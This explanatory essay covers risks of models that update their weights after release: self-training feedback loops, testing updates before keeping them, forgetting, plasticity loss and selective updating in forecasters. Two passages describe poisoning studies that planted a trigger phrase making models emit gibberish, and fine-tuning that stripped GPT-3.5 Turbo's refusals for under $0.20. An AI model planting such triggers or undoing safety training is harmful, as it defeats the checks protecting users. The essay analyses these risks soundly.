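A language model can fall into the same trap even when nobody asks it to be confident. In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights on the text it is processing, which lets it retain information after the text has left its context. If the model wrote that text itself, each update also changes how it writes the text it will train on next.

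In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) measured this over streams of 128,000 tokens. Each stream began with 8,000 tokens from a real book, and the model wrote the rest in 105 chunks. One copy of the model updated its weights after every chunk. A control copy also generated and read its own text but discarded the updates. At intervals, Luo and colleagues tested how well both copies predicted human-written passages.

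| Model | Extra loss from keeping the updates | How many times less probable the model finds the real next token |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.01 nats | About 20 |
| 760 million parameters | 6.00 nats | About 400 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.40 nats | About 1.5 |

The damage did not fall steadily as model size increased, so we can't tell from these three models whether larger ones would be safe. A short trial would have missed the damage, because the two copies performed almost equally over the first 16,000 tokens, the length used in earlier tests.

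To find the cause, Luo and colleagues let a frozen model write the text while a separate copy learned from it. The learner still trained entirely on machine-written text after the opening passage, but about 98 percent of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models. The harm came from the loop, in which a slightly worse model writes slightly worse text and then learns from it. By the end, the text written in the loop was almost entirely repetitive.

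They then gave saved, degraded text to a fresh copy of the smallest model. Reading it added 1.6 nats of loss on real text, and learning from it added another 2.3. Bad text in the context can therefore harm even a system with frozen weights. That harm can end when the text leaves the context, but harm to the weights remains.

How far the weights moved was a poor guide to the damage. The copy that learned from a frozen writer moved further than the copy in the loop, and a copy that learned from real text moved furthest but improved. This counts against safeguards that only limit the size of updates.

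Real text can interrupt the loop if it comes often enough. When Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 chunks with real ones at even intervals, 6 percent of the harm remained. When the same 33 chunks came in bursts, about 60 percent remained. Restoring the weights every eight chunks removed 94 percent of the harm, but also more than half the benefit of learning from real text.

### Testing each update before keeping it

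Luo and colleagues' own remedy is to test every update before keeping it. The program applies the update to a temporary copy of the weights, then compares the copy with the original on real text from outside the generated stream. It keeps the update only if the copy predicts that text at least as well.

On the self-generated streams, the test accepted only 22 of 936 proposed updates for the 125-million-parameter model and 18 of 312 for the 760-million-parameter one. The final loss was within 0.07 nats of the control that never learned from its own text. When the stream consisted of real text, the test accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model did slightly better than one that accepted them all. The test thus prevented damage from generated text without blocking useful learning from real text, but it didn't make a model's own text good training data.

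For agents, the test can measure task success instead of text prediction. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model trained on all its own actions succeeded 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent for one without these updates. Testing updates before accepting them raised success to 18.5 percent, and 10 of 180 were accepted. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two of three models that received every update without testing could no longer complete any of 134 new tasks, while models whose updates were tested completed 88 to 94 percent.

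The method depends on trustworthy data that still describe the world. When no new real text arrives, the program tests updates on text saved from the start of the stream. That is reasonable if human language has not changed, but after an unmodelled event the saved data may be out of date. A demand forecaster that tested its updates on February's figures would have rejected the corrections it needed in the lockdown. It would have needed to test them on new demand figures, which arrive one day at a time.

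### What else an update can damage

Testing an updated model on one kind of data can't show how the update affected its other abilities. Hou and colleagues review studies in which continued training weakened models' reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of particular fields. Larger models lost more, within a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable because the models still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented this. Mixing a little of the original training data into the new data also helped. In one study, models with up to 10 billion parameters learned from new text this way with almost no loss of performance on the old text.

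A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things, even when it doesn't have to remember old ones. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by training a network on thousands of small tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, but the 2023 experiments measured plasticity, not forgetting.

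Outsiders can also change a system that learns from whatever it meets. In 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added the documents during the original training, but a model that updates itself on users' messages or web pages after release would be open to similar attacks, and people would have less time to inspect the data. Checking updates on ordinary text might not reveal the problem, because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears.

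Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later updates can undo this, as they can any other learned behaviour, even without an attacker. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the figures may not carry over to current ones. Still, a developer who tests a frozen model knows that the same model is in use, whereas tests of a model that keeps updating itself go out of date.

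### Updating less often

If most updates carry some risk, a system might do better to make fewer of them. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, compare a forecaster that updates at every step with one that waits for evidence to build up. The second keeps a running total

evidence = λ × old evidence + latest surprise

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the surprise comes from the latest forecast error. It updates only when the total passes a threshold, and then reduces the total.

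With λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 4, a single surprise of 3 fades without causing an update, while a surprise of 1 at each step passes the threshold on the eighth step. The rule therefore ignores isolated shocks but responds late when a small, lasting change begins.

Soriano and colleagues attached a small set of adjustable weights to a frozen forecaster and varied only the rule for updating them. The table gives the mean squared error for some of their data sets (lower is better).

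| Data | Frozen | Selective updates | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, gradual change | 1.945 | 0.519 | 0.517 |
| Artificial, switching regimes | 1.912 | 0.564 | 0.562 |
| Artificial, designed to test selective updating | 1.283 | 1.033 | 1.034 |
| Electricity demand | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Road traffic | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Exchange rates | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

Across seven artificial streams, the selective rule made about half as many updates as continuous updating and kept 98.9 percent of the improvement. Continuous updating was very slightly more accurate overall, so the main advantage of waiting was fewer changes to the weights.

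On the eight real data sets, neither continuous nor selective updating improved on the frozen model. Soriano and colleagues found material drift in only two of them, traffic and exchange rates. For exchange-rate forecasts 720 steps ahead, continuous updating had a squared error 1.8 percent higher than selective updating, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and was not clear at shorter ranges.

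On the exchange rates, the most strongly drifting of the real data sets, a much simpler model called NLinear had an error of 0.659, well below all three versions of the forecaster, including both that changed their weights. NLinear subtracts the latest value from its inputs, applies fixed weights, and adds the latest value back. Like Clements and Hendry's intercept correction, it adjusts to a change in level at once, without updating any parameters. The comparison is only weak evidence about larger updates, because only a small part of the forecaster could change.
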